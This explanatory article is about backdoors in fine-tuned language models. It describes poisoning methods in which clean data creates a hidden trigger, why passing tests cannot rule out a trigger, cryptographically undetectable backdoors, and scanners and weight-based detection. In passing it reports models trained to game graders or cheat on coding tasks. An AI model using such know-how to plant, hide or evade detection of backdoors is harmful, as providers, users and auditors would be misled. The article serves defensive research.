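The team also tried to repair models trained only on insecure code by training them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding message, the rate rose about tenfold to 0.41%, whereas GPT-4o without fine-tuning had a rate of zero. The remaining problem is small, since 0.41% would be about ten answers across three training runs with 800 answers each. Further benign training therefore looks like a useful repair, though a tester who used only the standard questions would think it more complete than it was.

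These experiments don't show that the models would have passed OpenAI's own checks. OpenAI gave the team access to fine-tuning without its safety filters, and the questions measured general misbehaviour, whereas challenge prompts mostly measure refusals.

### Clean data that creates a backdoor

In the recipe and code experiments, harmless data narrowed a problem that the bad data could cause by itself. Adding harmless data can also create a backdoor that the bad data alone would not. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) demonstrated this with a speaker trigger, the user's first name.

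Researchers told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users with one particular first name. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists, and it never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German on 72% of ordinary prompts that mentioned the name and on none that didn't.

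Longer training doesn't explain the result. Another copy trained on the 5,000 lists alone, for as many steps as the large mixture had needed, still produced no German. Training on twenty times as many lists from the German-speaking model, with no clean ones, led to German at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name always appear together, so either could be the reason for the German. Training favours small changes to the model, and it is easier to associate German with the number task, which takes up most of the prompt, than with a single name. An ordinary conversation that mentions the name doesn't involve the number task, so the German never appears. The clean examples contain the same task without any influence of German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The predicted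 strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is 1 if the clean examples closely match the poisoned ones and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c stand for training's resistance to blaming the task and the name, with c much larger than a. Using the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, and adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

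The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. General instruction data had no such effect in the German experiment. However, the formula wrongly predicts that poisoned examples can never create the backdoor without clean ones. A second small model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned examples alone.

The effect also occurs when the bad behavior is visible in the training data, not just when the signals are hidden in lists of numbers. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for its tasks under a system message that told it to do whatever passed the grading. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that message, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When clean examples made up 80% of the training data, the rate rose to 15.7% under that message but stayed at 4.5%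 under a normal one.

Clarke and colleagues tested only small models on data they built for the purpose, and nobody has yet shown the effect in a customer's real training file. But the setting is plausible for a fine-tuning service. If the bookshop buys 5,000 dialogues from a supplier and mixes them with 100,000 of its own, a trial model trained only on the supplier's dialogues could look harmless even though the final model isn't.

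### Telling a backdoor from an ordinary instruction

Nearly every chat model answers in Spanish when a user asks it to. Developers trained the model to do this, so the behaviour is a backdoor under a literal reading of the definition. Hughes and colleagues use this example to argue that a model already contains a "near-infinite number of backdoor-like things". A detector that looked for any conditional behaviour would constantly raise false alarms.

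Looking inside the model doesn't settle whether a backdoor trigger differs from an ordinary instruction. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compares Gaperon's Latin triggers with ordinary text in French and German. It ranks the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, by how much each affects the output language. Depending on the model and language, three to six of the ten most important heads for the trigger were also among the ten most important for ordinary text, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. Kulumba and colleagues did find a difference in the middle of the network, where the trigger's signal takes a form that a detector trained on ordinary French doesn't recognise. But they didn't compare the trigger with a plain instruction to answer in French, so their result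 doesn't show whether backdoors differ from instructions.

The difference has to come from outside the model, and intent, concealment and harm are the obvious candidates.

| Conditional behaviour | Did someone plant it? | Would users expect it? | Is it harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat model answers in Spanish when told to | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gaperon switches to French after a Latin phrase | Yes | No | No |
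| DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when told it is for Tibet | Probably not | No | Yes |
| A customer's model drops its refusals after a password | Yes | Only the customer | Yes |

Although intent is the most natural criterion, a provider can't determine it from a training file, and DeepSeek-R1's users would get the same insecure code whether or not somebody had planned it. Intent does affect who can exploit the behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that work only for someone who holds a secret key, whereas anyone might discover and use an unplanned weakness.

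The Spanish example seems innocent because nothing is concealed. The user asks for Spanish, so anyone reading the prompt could predict the reply, whereas nobody could predict a reply in French from a question about herons. But a concealed trigger can also be harmless. For example, a shop might have its chatbot reveal staff discounts after a private phrase, and the provider would have no reason to object.

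Harm is the most useful criterion for deciding whether to block a model, but it doesn't distinguish a backdoor from a general loss of caution. Providers therefore also need to consider the condition under which the harm occurs. They should worry about a model that does something forbidden under a condition that ordinary tests are unlikely to meet, whoever caused the behavior.

This working definition requires the provider to know what it forbids. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that defenders must make some assumption of this kind, because without one they can't distinguish a planted trigger from any other feature of the data. They assume that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model. Hughes and colleagues, like Iwahana and colleagues, assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. OpenAI's 13 categories of harm provide part of that knowledge,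 but they would not cover a shopping assistant that praises one brand whenever a customer mentions a rival.

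## Why passing tests cannot show that no trigger exists

If a fine-tuned model refuses all 330 harmful requests that a provider sends it, the result is almost no evidence of whether the model has a backdoor, for most of the triggers a model can learn. This argument depends on three premises, each of which can fail.

One premise is that the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, but real models don't always do so. In the experiments with poisonous recipes, GPT-4.1 misbehaved even on some of the standard questions, so a tester could have caught it without mentioning fish.

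The argument also assumes that the tester doesn't know the trigger. A provider can look for clues in the training file, but a fixed set of challenge prompts doesn't use them.

Finally, testers can try only a small fraction of the possible triggers. There are 10^15 three-token strings, so a tester who tries a million of them has ruled out only one in every billion.

If all three premises hold, a backdoored model and a clean one will almost certainly give the same test results. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little the tester learns. Let p be the chance that a random test prompt exposes the backdoor, and suppose that a clean model always passes. After n independent prompts without a failure,

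odds of a backdoor after the test = odds before the test × (1 − p)^n

Suppose the provider initially believes that 1% of its customers' models have a backdoor. If each test prompt has a 1% chance of triggering an existing backdoor, a clean result on 330 prompts is good evidence, because it cuts the probability that the model has one from 1% to about 0.04%. If the chance per prompt is one in a billion, the same result only cuts the probability to 0.9999997%.

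### The chance of missing a trigger

The factor (1 − p)^n is the chance that the test misses a backdoor that is there. One random prompt misses it with probability 1 − p. If the prompts are independent, the chance that all n of them miss is the product of n such factors. To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, the tester needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

and therefore

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is close to −3.

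| Chance that one prompt exposes the backdoor | Chance that 330 prompts do | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 28% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.03% | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00003% | about 3 billion |

Running three billion prompts at 1,000 a second would take 35 days. A provider might do that for one suspicious model, but OpenAI's customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models.

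The relevant p is often smaller than the frequency of the trigger. Suppose that one test prompt in a million contains the trigger, that the backdoor affects only requests about fraud, which make up one prompt in eleven, and that it works half the time. Then p is about one in 22 million, and the tester needs 66 million prompts. A judge that misses some harmful replies would raise the number further.

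Sending more prompts helps find a trigger only if the prompts are new. A tester who sends the same 330 prompts a thousand times will learn more about how the model answers them, but if none contains the trigger, none of the 330,000 replies can reveal it.

### Rare in testing, common in use

A malicious customer who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt, so the backdoor will work just as well whether one in a thousand ordinary prompts contains the trigger or one in a billion.

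Ordinary users are unlikely to set off a rare trigger by accident. If a service handles ten million ordinary prompts a day, a one-in-a-billion trigger will appear by chance about once every 100 days. A provider that estimated harm from its test results would be roughly right about these accidents but completely wrong about deliberate use by the customer who planted the trigger.

The same mismatch can arise without an attacker. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers tested it on data with very little snow. A driver in a snowy region encounters snow on almost every trip. Similarly, a software company whose coding template sets off misaligned answers encounters the trigger whenever it uses that template.

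### Limits for testers who see only the replies

Srivastava turns this mismatch into theorems about black-box testers. The tester's task is to estimate a model's risk, meaning the average harm of its replies in actual use on a scale from 0 to 1. Let q be the share of prompts in actual use that contain the trigger, and L the difference in average harm between replies to prompts with and without it. For a tester who draws n prompts at random from a test distribution, the expected error on at least one of two possible models is no less than

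(qL/4)(1 − p)^n

where p is now the chance that a test prompt contains the trigger.

The proof compares a safe model with one that becomes harmful only when the trigger appears. Suppose half of the prompts in use contain the trigger and every triggered reply is as harmful as possible. The risk is 0 for the safe model and 0.5 for the other. If the tests never contained the trigger, the tester has the same evidence in both cases and must give the same estimate. An estimate of 0.25 is wrong by 0.25 for either model, and any other estimate is worse for one of them. Srivastava's formula guarantees only an error of at least 0.125, half this amount, because one step of the proof is looser than it needs to be.

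Srivastava proves that choosing each prompt based on earlier replies doesn't help against triggers chosen in a particular random way. With such triggers, every prompt has the same chance p of containing one, and a prompt that misses doesn't help the tester choose the next one. The chance of finding a trigger in n prompts is then at most np. With a million prompts and a p of one in a billion, the chance is at most 0.1%.

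The resulting bound on the tester's error is much weaker than the bound for random prompts:

(pL/4)(1 − np)

This bound depends on p where the other has q, so for a one-in-a-billion trigger the guaranteed error is less than a billionth. This is because Srivastava fixes the users' prompts before drawing the trigger, which makes the trigger as rare in use as in testing. That assumption fails if the prompts in use can depend on the trigger, as they do when a malicious customer sends it deliberately. The comparison of two indistinguishable models then applies again, and the error is on the scale of L.

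Srivastava instead uses cryptography to obtain a large gap for adaptive testers. The method relies on a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse without a secret. Anyone with the secret can produce triggers at will, while a tester with realistic computing power does barely better than a coin toss. This works only if the tester can't compute the function in the easy direction. That might be true of an outsider who can only send prompts, but a provider has the weights, which contain the function.

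### Many candidates and weak signals

The argument so far has assumed that a single prompt containing the trigger reveals the backdoor. In practice, the trigger may only make a bad reply somewhat more likely, in which case the tester has to try each candidate several times. In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) work out how the testing effort grows for reinforcement-learning policies, which are systems that learn from rewards what action to take in each situation.

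In their model there are M candidate situations. In a clean policy, actions follow the same normal pattern in all of them. In a backdoored policy, one unknown situation produces a slightly different pattern. The strength of the signal, β, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two patterns, which measures how much evidence one observation provides on average for telling them apart. Shihab and colleagues prove that a reliable test needs a number of observations proportional to

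M/β

Observing a policy in any situation other than its trigger provides no evidence against it. The tester doesn't know which of the M situations is the trigger, so if each is equally likely, n observations provide on average at most nβ/M units of evidence against the policy. For the false alarm and miss rates to add up to no more than a third, n must be at least 8M/(9β).

Suppose a language model normally answers a certain borderline request half the time, and one of 1,000 candidate triggers raises this to 90%. Then β is about 0.51 and the tester needs at least 1,700 replies. If the trigger raises the rate only to 60%, β is about 0.02 and the minimum is about 44,000. A subtle backdoor therefore takes more replies to find, although it is also less useful to the person who planted it.

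The formula gives no useful bound when a trigger turns certain refusal into certain compliance, because β is then infinite. Shihab and colleagues have a second theorem for this case. If each query can single out at most b of the M candidates, n queries identify the right one with probability at most (nb + 1)/M. With 1,024 candidates and b equal to 1, a tester needs at least 921 queries for a 90% chance. The tester can raise b by packing many strings into one prompt.

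A search through many candidates can still be easy if each answer rules out a large share of them. Shihab and colleagues show this with an agent that takes one of the shortest routes across a square grid. An 8 by 8 grid has 3,432 such routes, but an auditor can identify the agent's route in 14 queries by asking for its next move at each step. The first answer alone eliminates half of the routes. The search becomes hard when a wrong guess rules out only that guess. How hard a language model's trigger is to find therefore depends on whether a near miss, such as two of the three words in a trigger phrase, changes the model's behaviour enough for a tester to notice.

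### Triggers as hard to find as a forged signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, the 2022 work on backdoors with secret keys, proves that near misses need not help at all. The proof uses digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update really comes from them. The company signs messages with a secret key and publishes a second key for checking signatures. Anyone can check a signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid one, even after seeing valid signatures on many other messages.

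*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes a backdoor whose trigger is a valid digital signature inside the input. The backdoored model gives the same output as the original on every input without a valid signature. A tester without the secret key would therefore have to forge a signature to find any input on which the two models differ. If the signature scheme is secure, there is no fast way to do this, and neither careful choice of prompts nor any realistic number of them will help.

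The result holds even for a tester who can read the whole model, because knowing how to check a signature doesn't help anyone make one. But such a tester might well notice the signature check, which would be reason enough to reject the model. The theorem's guarantee that the backdoor's existence stays hidden applies only to black-box testers. A provider that recognised the check could even run it on each incoming prompt to see whether it contained the trigger.

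The proof also shows that seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help an observer create a new one. A provider that blocked every triggered prompt it had seen would therefore still not know what the next one would look like.

The paper's attacker is a company that trains a classifier for a bank and can build anything into the model. In a fine-tuning service, the provider trains the model, and the suspected attacker is the customer, who supplies the examples. The proof does not show that a model would learn to check digital signatures from examples, and this seems very difficult to learn that way.

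### Testers who can read the weights

Under a stronger kind of undetectability, even someone inspecting the weights would find nothing suspicious. The 2022 paper achieves this for a few simple networks with one hidden layer of random features. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers used to set up the features. Telling the resulting network from a clean one would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

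*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to neural networks of any design, provided that their makers obfuscate them after training. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it produces the same outputs but its workings are unintelligible. The paper also has a version for language models, which assumes a suitable way of hiding messages in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. A fine-tuning provider is also unlikely to encounter this form of the problem, because it has no reason to obfuscate a model before inspecting it.

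These results assume a tester with limited computing power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) remove that assumption in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They prove that, for a certain class of deep networks, backdoored and honestly trained models are so statistically similar that even a tester with unlimited computing power who reads every weight has almost no chance of telling them apart.

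The class is fairly narrow:

- Information flows through the network in one direction, from layer to layer.
- The first layer is a table of random numbers from a normal distribution. It has many more inputs than outputs, and training leaves it unchanged.
- In the later layers, a small change in the input can't cause a very large change in the output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

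The backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that produces almost the same output. In a system that compares images, for example, this could make two different pictures look like a match. It doesn't unlock forbidden replies, so it also differs from the backdoors that worry a fine-tuning provider.

Even a tester with unlimited computing power, who could try every pair of inputs, could not detect this kind of backdoor. The tester would find pairs that produce almost the same output, but honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs. The dishonest trainer knows one from the start, while everyone else faces an infeasible search, and no inspection of the model can reveal what the trainer knows.

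The strength of the guarantee depends on how much the first layer compresses its input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the best tester's advantage is at most the square root of the ratio of outputs to inputs. With 10,000 times as many inputs as outputs, that limit is 0.01, and the tester would guess right at most about 50.5% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, with 784 inputs and 256 outputs in the first layer. The limit there is 0.57, which would allow a tester to be right nearly 80% of the time. The demonstration therefore shows that the backdoor works, but not that it is undetectable at that size.

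Other researchers have studied networks closer to those companies use. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) report backdoors in standard image classifiers that resisted several common defences. They conjecture, but don't prove, that these backdoors are undetectable. They also describe earlier work on transformer language models in which even a tester with the weights can't feasibly set off the backdoor. As with the signature backdoor, the guarantee is only that testers can't feasibly find the trigger, and they may still be able to detect that someone has tampered with the model.

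### When a defender can win

A provider doesn't have to find the trigger before release if it can recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original model, which answers yes or no to each input, and the distribution from which inputs will come.
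2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input, or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can read the whole model, and the attacker knows the defender's method.

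The random choice of trigger is essential. If attackers could pick their own, they could make two models so symmetrical that nobody could tell which was the original and which had been altered. Of the conditions, this one fits a fine-tuning service least well, because a malicious customer chooses the trigger.

Under these rules, a defender with unlimited computing power wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of models. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "answer yes above some cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1. Some cutoff gives either answer for any single number, but no cutoff gives yes for 3 and no for 5.

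The defender can win by predicting what a normal model would answer. The defender collects the suspect model's answers on a random sample of inputs and uses them to predict its answer on the input being checked. Because the altered inputs are rare, a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at least a four in five chance of containing none of them. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect model's actual answer. According to the proof, the chance of a wrong decision is at most about 15dε.

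A rarer trigger is therefore easier for this defender to handle, but harder for a tester to find. Large networks typically have a VC dimension at least as large as their number of weights. If the VC dimension is ten billion, the method gives no guarantee against a backdoor that affects one input in a billion, but it fails at most about 0.015% of the time against one that affects one input in 10^15.

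The general version of this method takes exponentially long to run, but Christiano and colleagues show that a fast version exists for every class of models that a fast algorithm can learn from random examples. For some classes, defending is even easier than learning. A decision tree, for instance, runs an input through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives the output at the end of the branch. If the inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, only one in 2^k reaches the end of a given branch with k questions. An alteration that affects very few inputs must involve an unusually long branch, so the defender can flag any input that ends up on one. This takes no longer than running the tree once.

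Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence exists for the much broader class of all reasonably small logical circuits. The attacker can obfuscate a circuit so that even a defender who has both the circuit and the trigger input cannot tell that the circuit treats that input specially. Real neural networks are flexible enough to make this result worrying. But it shows only that some circuits in the class defeat every fast defender, and the proof uses circuits that a cryptographer designed for that purpose.

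### Do the worst cases matter?

Most customers are not cryptographers, and a backdoor that a model learned from a few thousand examples may be much easier to find than one designed to be undetectable. This is a serious objection to applying the theorems to fine-tuning services, and the people who proved them mostly accept it. Srivastava notes that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply the same of typical trained models. The 2022 paper points out that existing statistical defences would probably expose backdoors planted through poisoned training data. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuit.

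Learned triggers also tend to work when the input only approximately matches them. The words of Gaperon's Latin phrase work in almost any order, and the models trained on poisonous seafood recipes reacted to fishing trips and maritime businesses. These approximate matches give a tester hints, which the worst-case constructions are designed to prevent. Practical search methods try to use such hints to approach a trigger step by step instead of guessing it all at once.

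However, Christiano and colleagues consider it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense. A trigger can be hard to see among billions of weights even if nobody deliberately hid it, and researchers still struggle to work out how large networks compute their answers.

On balance, the objection seems right about the cryptographic theorems. They show that a good enough test need not exist for every possible model, but they are poor evidence of how hard it is to find a backdoor in a typical customer's model, and no evidence that backdoors are common. The 1% in the Bayes' rule calculation was only an example, and the fact that some backdoors would be undetectable if they existed gives a provider no reason to raise its own estimate.

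Despite this objection, a clean test still does not show that a model is clean. The formula (1 − p)^n involves no cryptography and applies to careless and ingenious backdoors alike. If Gaperon's phrase works in five orders rather than one, the chance that a random nine-token string matches it rises from one in 10^45 to about five in 10^45. A search that follows hints might benefit a great deal from the blurring, but a fixed list of 330 requests would not.

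The theorems also leave out much of what a fine-tuning provider knows. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, may be enough to detect a trigger despite obfuscation. In their own circuit example, a defender who had the secret number used to build the circuit could easily spot the trigger. In one case in the 2022 paper, the tester sees both the weights and the training data and still fails, but there the attacker controls the random numbers used in training. In a fine-tuning service, the provider generates those numbers. The customer can at most choose the seed that starts the generator, and has to put the backdoor in the training examples, which the provider can read.

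## Searching the model for an unknown trigger

A tester can find a three-token trigger one token at a time if each correct token makes the bad behaviour noticeably more likely. The tester tries all 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary in the first position, keeps the one that makes the behaviour most likely, and does the same for the second and third positions. This takes 300,000 guesses, whereas trying every three-token string would take 10^15.

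Learned backdoors leave other traces too, in the text a model produces, its activations and its weights.

### Triggers that work when incomplete

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) measured how much of a trigger must be present to activate a backdoor. They trained models to repeat a hostile sentence whenever a short marker appeared in the prompt, then tested random subsets of the marker's tokens. In Google's very small Gemma 3 270M, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the marker's five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The team saw no clear connection between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method.

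Triggers can also be inexact in wording or meaning. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tied a backdoor to one American president, and the names of two other presidents set it off in up to 97% of tests.

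A tester can build a trigger from scratch only if single tokens have a visible effect, and in a model like Phi-4-mini they may not. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could also train a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger. Their search therefore starts by getting a short list of candidate triggers from the model itself.

### A scanner that uses leaked training data

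Language models memorise some of their training examples and may reproduce them when given almost nothing to respond to. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones. Their scanner exploits this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
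2. It groups similar outputs and looks for fragments that recur in the largest group, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores its effect on the model.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best-scoring sequences changes the model's behaviour.

The score in the third step is an average over the ordinary prompts p:

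L(x) = average of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

where x is the candidate and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A trigger should make all three terms low. A measures attention, or how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the request that follows it. H measures the randomness of the reply, which collapses if the trigger always leads to the same sentence. D measures how probable the model's normal reply remains once the candidate is present.

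In the fourth step, the scanner tests for backdoors with a fixed reply by giving the model 24 simple questions that have different answers. It flags the model if adding a candidate trigger makes the replies much more alike.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the hostile-sentence backdoor (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for five of the six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt stated a certain year, including one trigger that looked nothing like the planted one.

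Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. At 95% confidence, the false positive rate could still be as high as 21%, and a provider may have hundreds of thousands of models to scan.

Two of the five misses happened because the second step dropped the trigger. In the other three, the scanner's best candidate was part of the hostile sentence itself. These counted as misses because the sentence doesn't work as a trigger, but a person reading the output would probably have realised something was wrong.

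Microsoft says that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when a trigger leads to a fixed reply. A fine-tuning provider has the files, but the second limit is more serious. A model that drops its refusals after a password still gives a different reply to each request. For insecure code, the team replaced the test for similar replies with a program that looks for security flaws, so someone had to decide in advance what kind of bad behaviour to look for. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as part of a wider defence.

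### When the model leaks very little

A backdoored model may also reveal almost none of its poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) let one of their own backdoored models generate text freely 512 times, and only one output was related to the backdoor.

Two factors likely explain the difference. The trigger depended on the meaning of the prompt, so the model had no fixed string to memorise. Also, only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments.

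Haselhorst and colleagues instead compare the suspect model with a clean one. Their main example is a model that quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user sounds obsessed with the series but not when a user merely mentions it. The tester takes a clean reference model and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Training minimises

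Σ_x Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖²

where r_l(x) and s_l(x) are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer l for prompt x. The ordinary prompts contain few or no triggers, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The tester then gives both models a new set of prompts and scores each prompt by how far apart their activations are:

score(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(r_l(x), s_l(x))]

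The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a prompt whose activations point in nearly the same direction in both models scores close to zero.

Prompts don't need to contain the trigger to get a high score. The team tested 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering one subject. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 standard deviations above. A tester who didn't know about this backdoor would therefore have seen its subject near the top of the list. The method also ranked the one relevant output second among the 512 free generations, so a tester could combine the two approaches.

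Triggered prompts scored at least seven standard deviations above harmless ones in all eight backdoored models the team tested, four of which were made by other researchers. The method was much weaker at finding political censorship in a DeepSeek model, where neither of the two relevant groups reached the top ten. When the team tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection, it worked on fewer than half of the triggered prompts.

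However, the method only ranks the groups, and even a clean model has a highest-scoring group, so a person has to judge whether the top subjects look suspicious. The team also placed a few of the groups close to known triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include such subjects. The method is unlikely to find a trigger that is a random string, because a random string has no related subjects.

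A fine-tuning provider has the original model as an ideal reference. But an honest customer's speciality would also stand out, because the reference would never have learned it. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this problem for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Almost all of its recent training involved graded tasks, so its high score on prompts about grading might reflect that training rather than the cheating. A provider could reduce the problem by training the reference on the customer's ordinary prompts too.

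### Searching for a known behaviour

A tester who knows what the backdoor does can look for inputs that produce that behaviour. *ToxScreen*, published in July 2026, is a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models for testing these searches. The backdoors make models stop refusing harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, or write negatively about everything or about one person. The tester can read the weights but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

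The simplest search is a vocabulary scan, which adds each candidate trigger to about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the bad behaviour follows. Hughes and colleagues scanned about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. The researchers put the trigger on the list themselves, so this shows that a scan can identify a trigger when the list includes it. At 1,000 prompts a second, scanning all 100,000 single tokens would take about four hours, but scanning every two-token string would take about 48 years.

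The scans also found many other strings that worked as triggers. In one backdoored Llama 3.1 8B, half of the random candidates produced harmful replies at least 53% of the time. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label harmful messages as safe, 97% of random candidates switched the label, so ranking the planted trigger first did not show that the scan could distinguish it from other strings. A model like this has become easy to jailbreak, because many inputs that nobody planted can also get past its safeguards.

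Gradient searches don't need a list. They calculate which changes to a string would make the bad behaviour more likely, make one of those changes, and repeat. In Hughes and colleagues' tests, these searches never recovered a planted trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, presumably because there were many and any of them would produce the bad behaviour.

To separate the two, the team used a second-order method, which looks at how the model's dependence on its weights changes with the input. Let B(θ, x) be a number, read from the activations, that shows how strongly a model with weights θ is inclined to refuse prompt x. The method calculates

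M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

and takes σ, a measure of the size of M. It then compares σ for a prompt with and without a candidate string c:

ρ(c) = σ(with c) / σ(without c)

A planted trigger tends to make the model's computation bypass the weights that normally produce refusals, so ρ falls sharply. A jailbreak lowers B but leaves the model more dependent on those weights. In *ToxScreen*, discarding strings with a ρ above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

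Hughes and colleagues report in their LessWrong post about the benchmark that this second-order method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient searches. The comparison probably favors the second-order method because it scored strings from a list, while the gradient searches had to build theirs from scratch. Still, the result shows that a planted trigger and a jailbreak can look different inside the model even when they have the same effect on its replies.

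Searches have had less success with triggers that depend on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the model's internal features to work back from a known bad behaviour to the situation that causes it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### Searching without access to the weights

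An outsider who can only send prompts has less evidence to work with, but can still use the model's replies to search for a trigger. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and send the model's reply back to it as the next prompt, repeating this up to ten times. They expect the text to drift towards the data the model was fine-tuned on. In one backdoored model, a chain that began with a request for help had moved to the subject of data by the third step. The model's output at the fifth step was a request for the data, and the backdoor activated at the sixth.

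The researchers ran 20 such chains on each of six backdoored models. The backdoor activated in 23 of 1,067 steps (2.16%), compared with 10 of 1,200 (0.83%) when they sent the same prompts repeatedly without feeding back the replies. All ten activations from repeated prompts came from one model and one prompt, a request for help with lost login details, which was already close to the backdoor's subject. The feedback loop activated the backdoor from 23 of the 120 combinations of starting prompt and model.

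Hasan and Hossain count five of the six models as detected, but the results for one of them, Llama 3.2, do not support this. The loop raised one alarm on the backdoored version and two on the clean version. One of the two false alarms came from a list of uses for image recognition that mentioned surveillance cameras.

The test was also unusually easy. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the training data, and the triggers were openly suspicious requests, such as asking for passwords. Ordinary challenge prompts about hacking and fraud would probably have set off many of these backdoors sooner. The loop would be more useful if it could find triggers that challenge prompts miss, but this experiment didn't test that.

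### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. Fine-tuning changes a table of weights W by some amount ΔW. If it taught the model to watch for a particular token, ΔW should have an unusually large effect on that token. For token k, this effect is

σ(k) = ‖ΔW·x(k)‖

where x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that part of the model. The tester measures x(k) in the original model, which is trusted.

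Ranking tokens by σ(k) alone doesn't work, because every fine-tune of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the same quantity for about five clean fine-tunes and asks how unusual the suspect's value is:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

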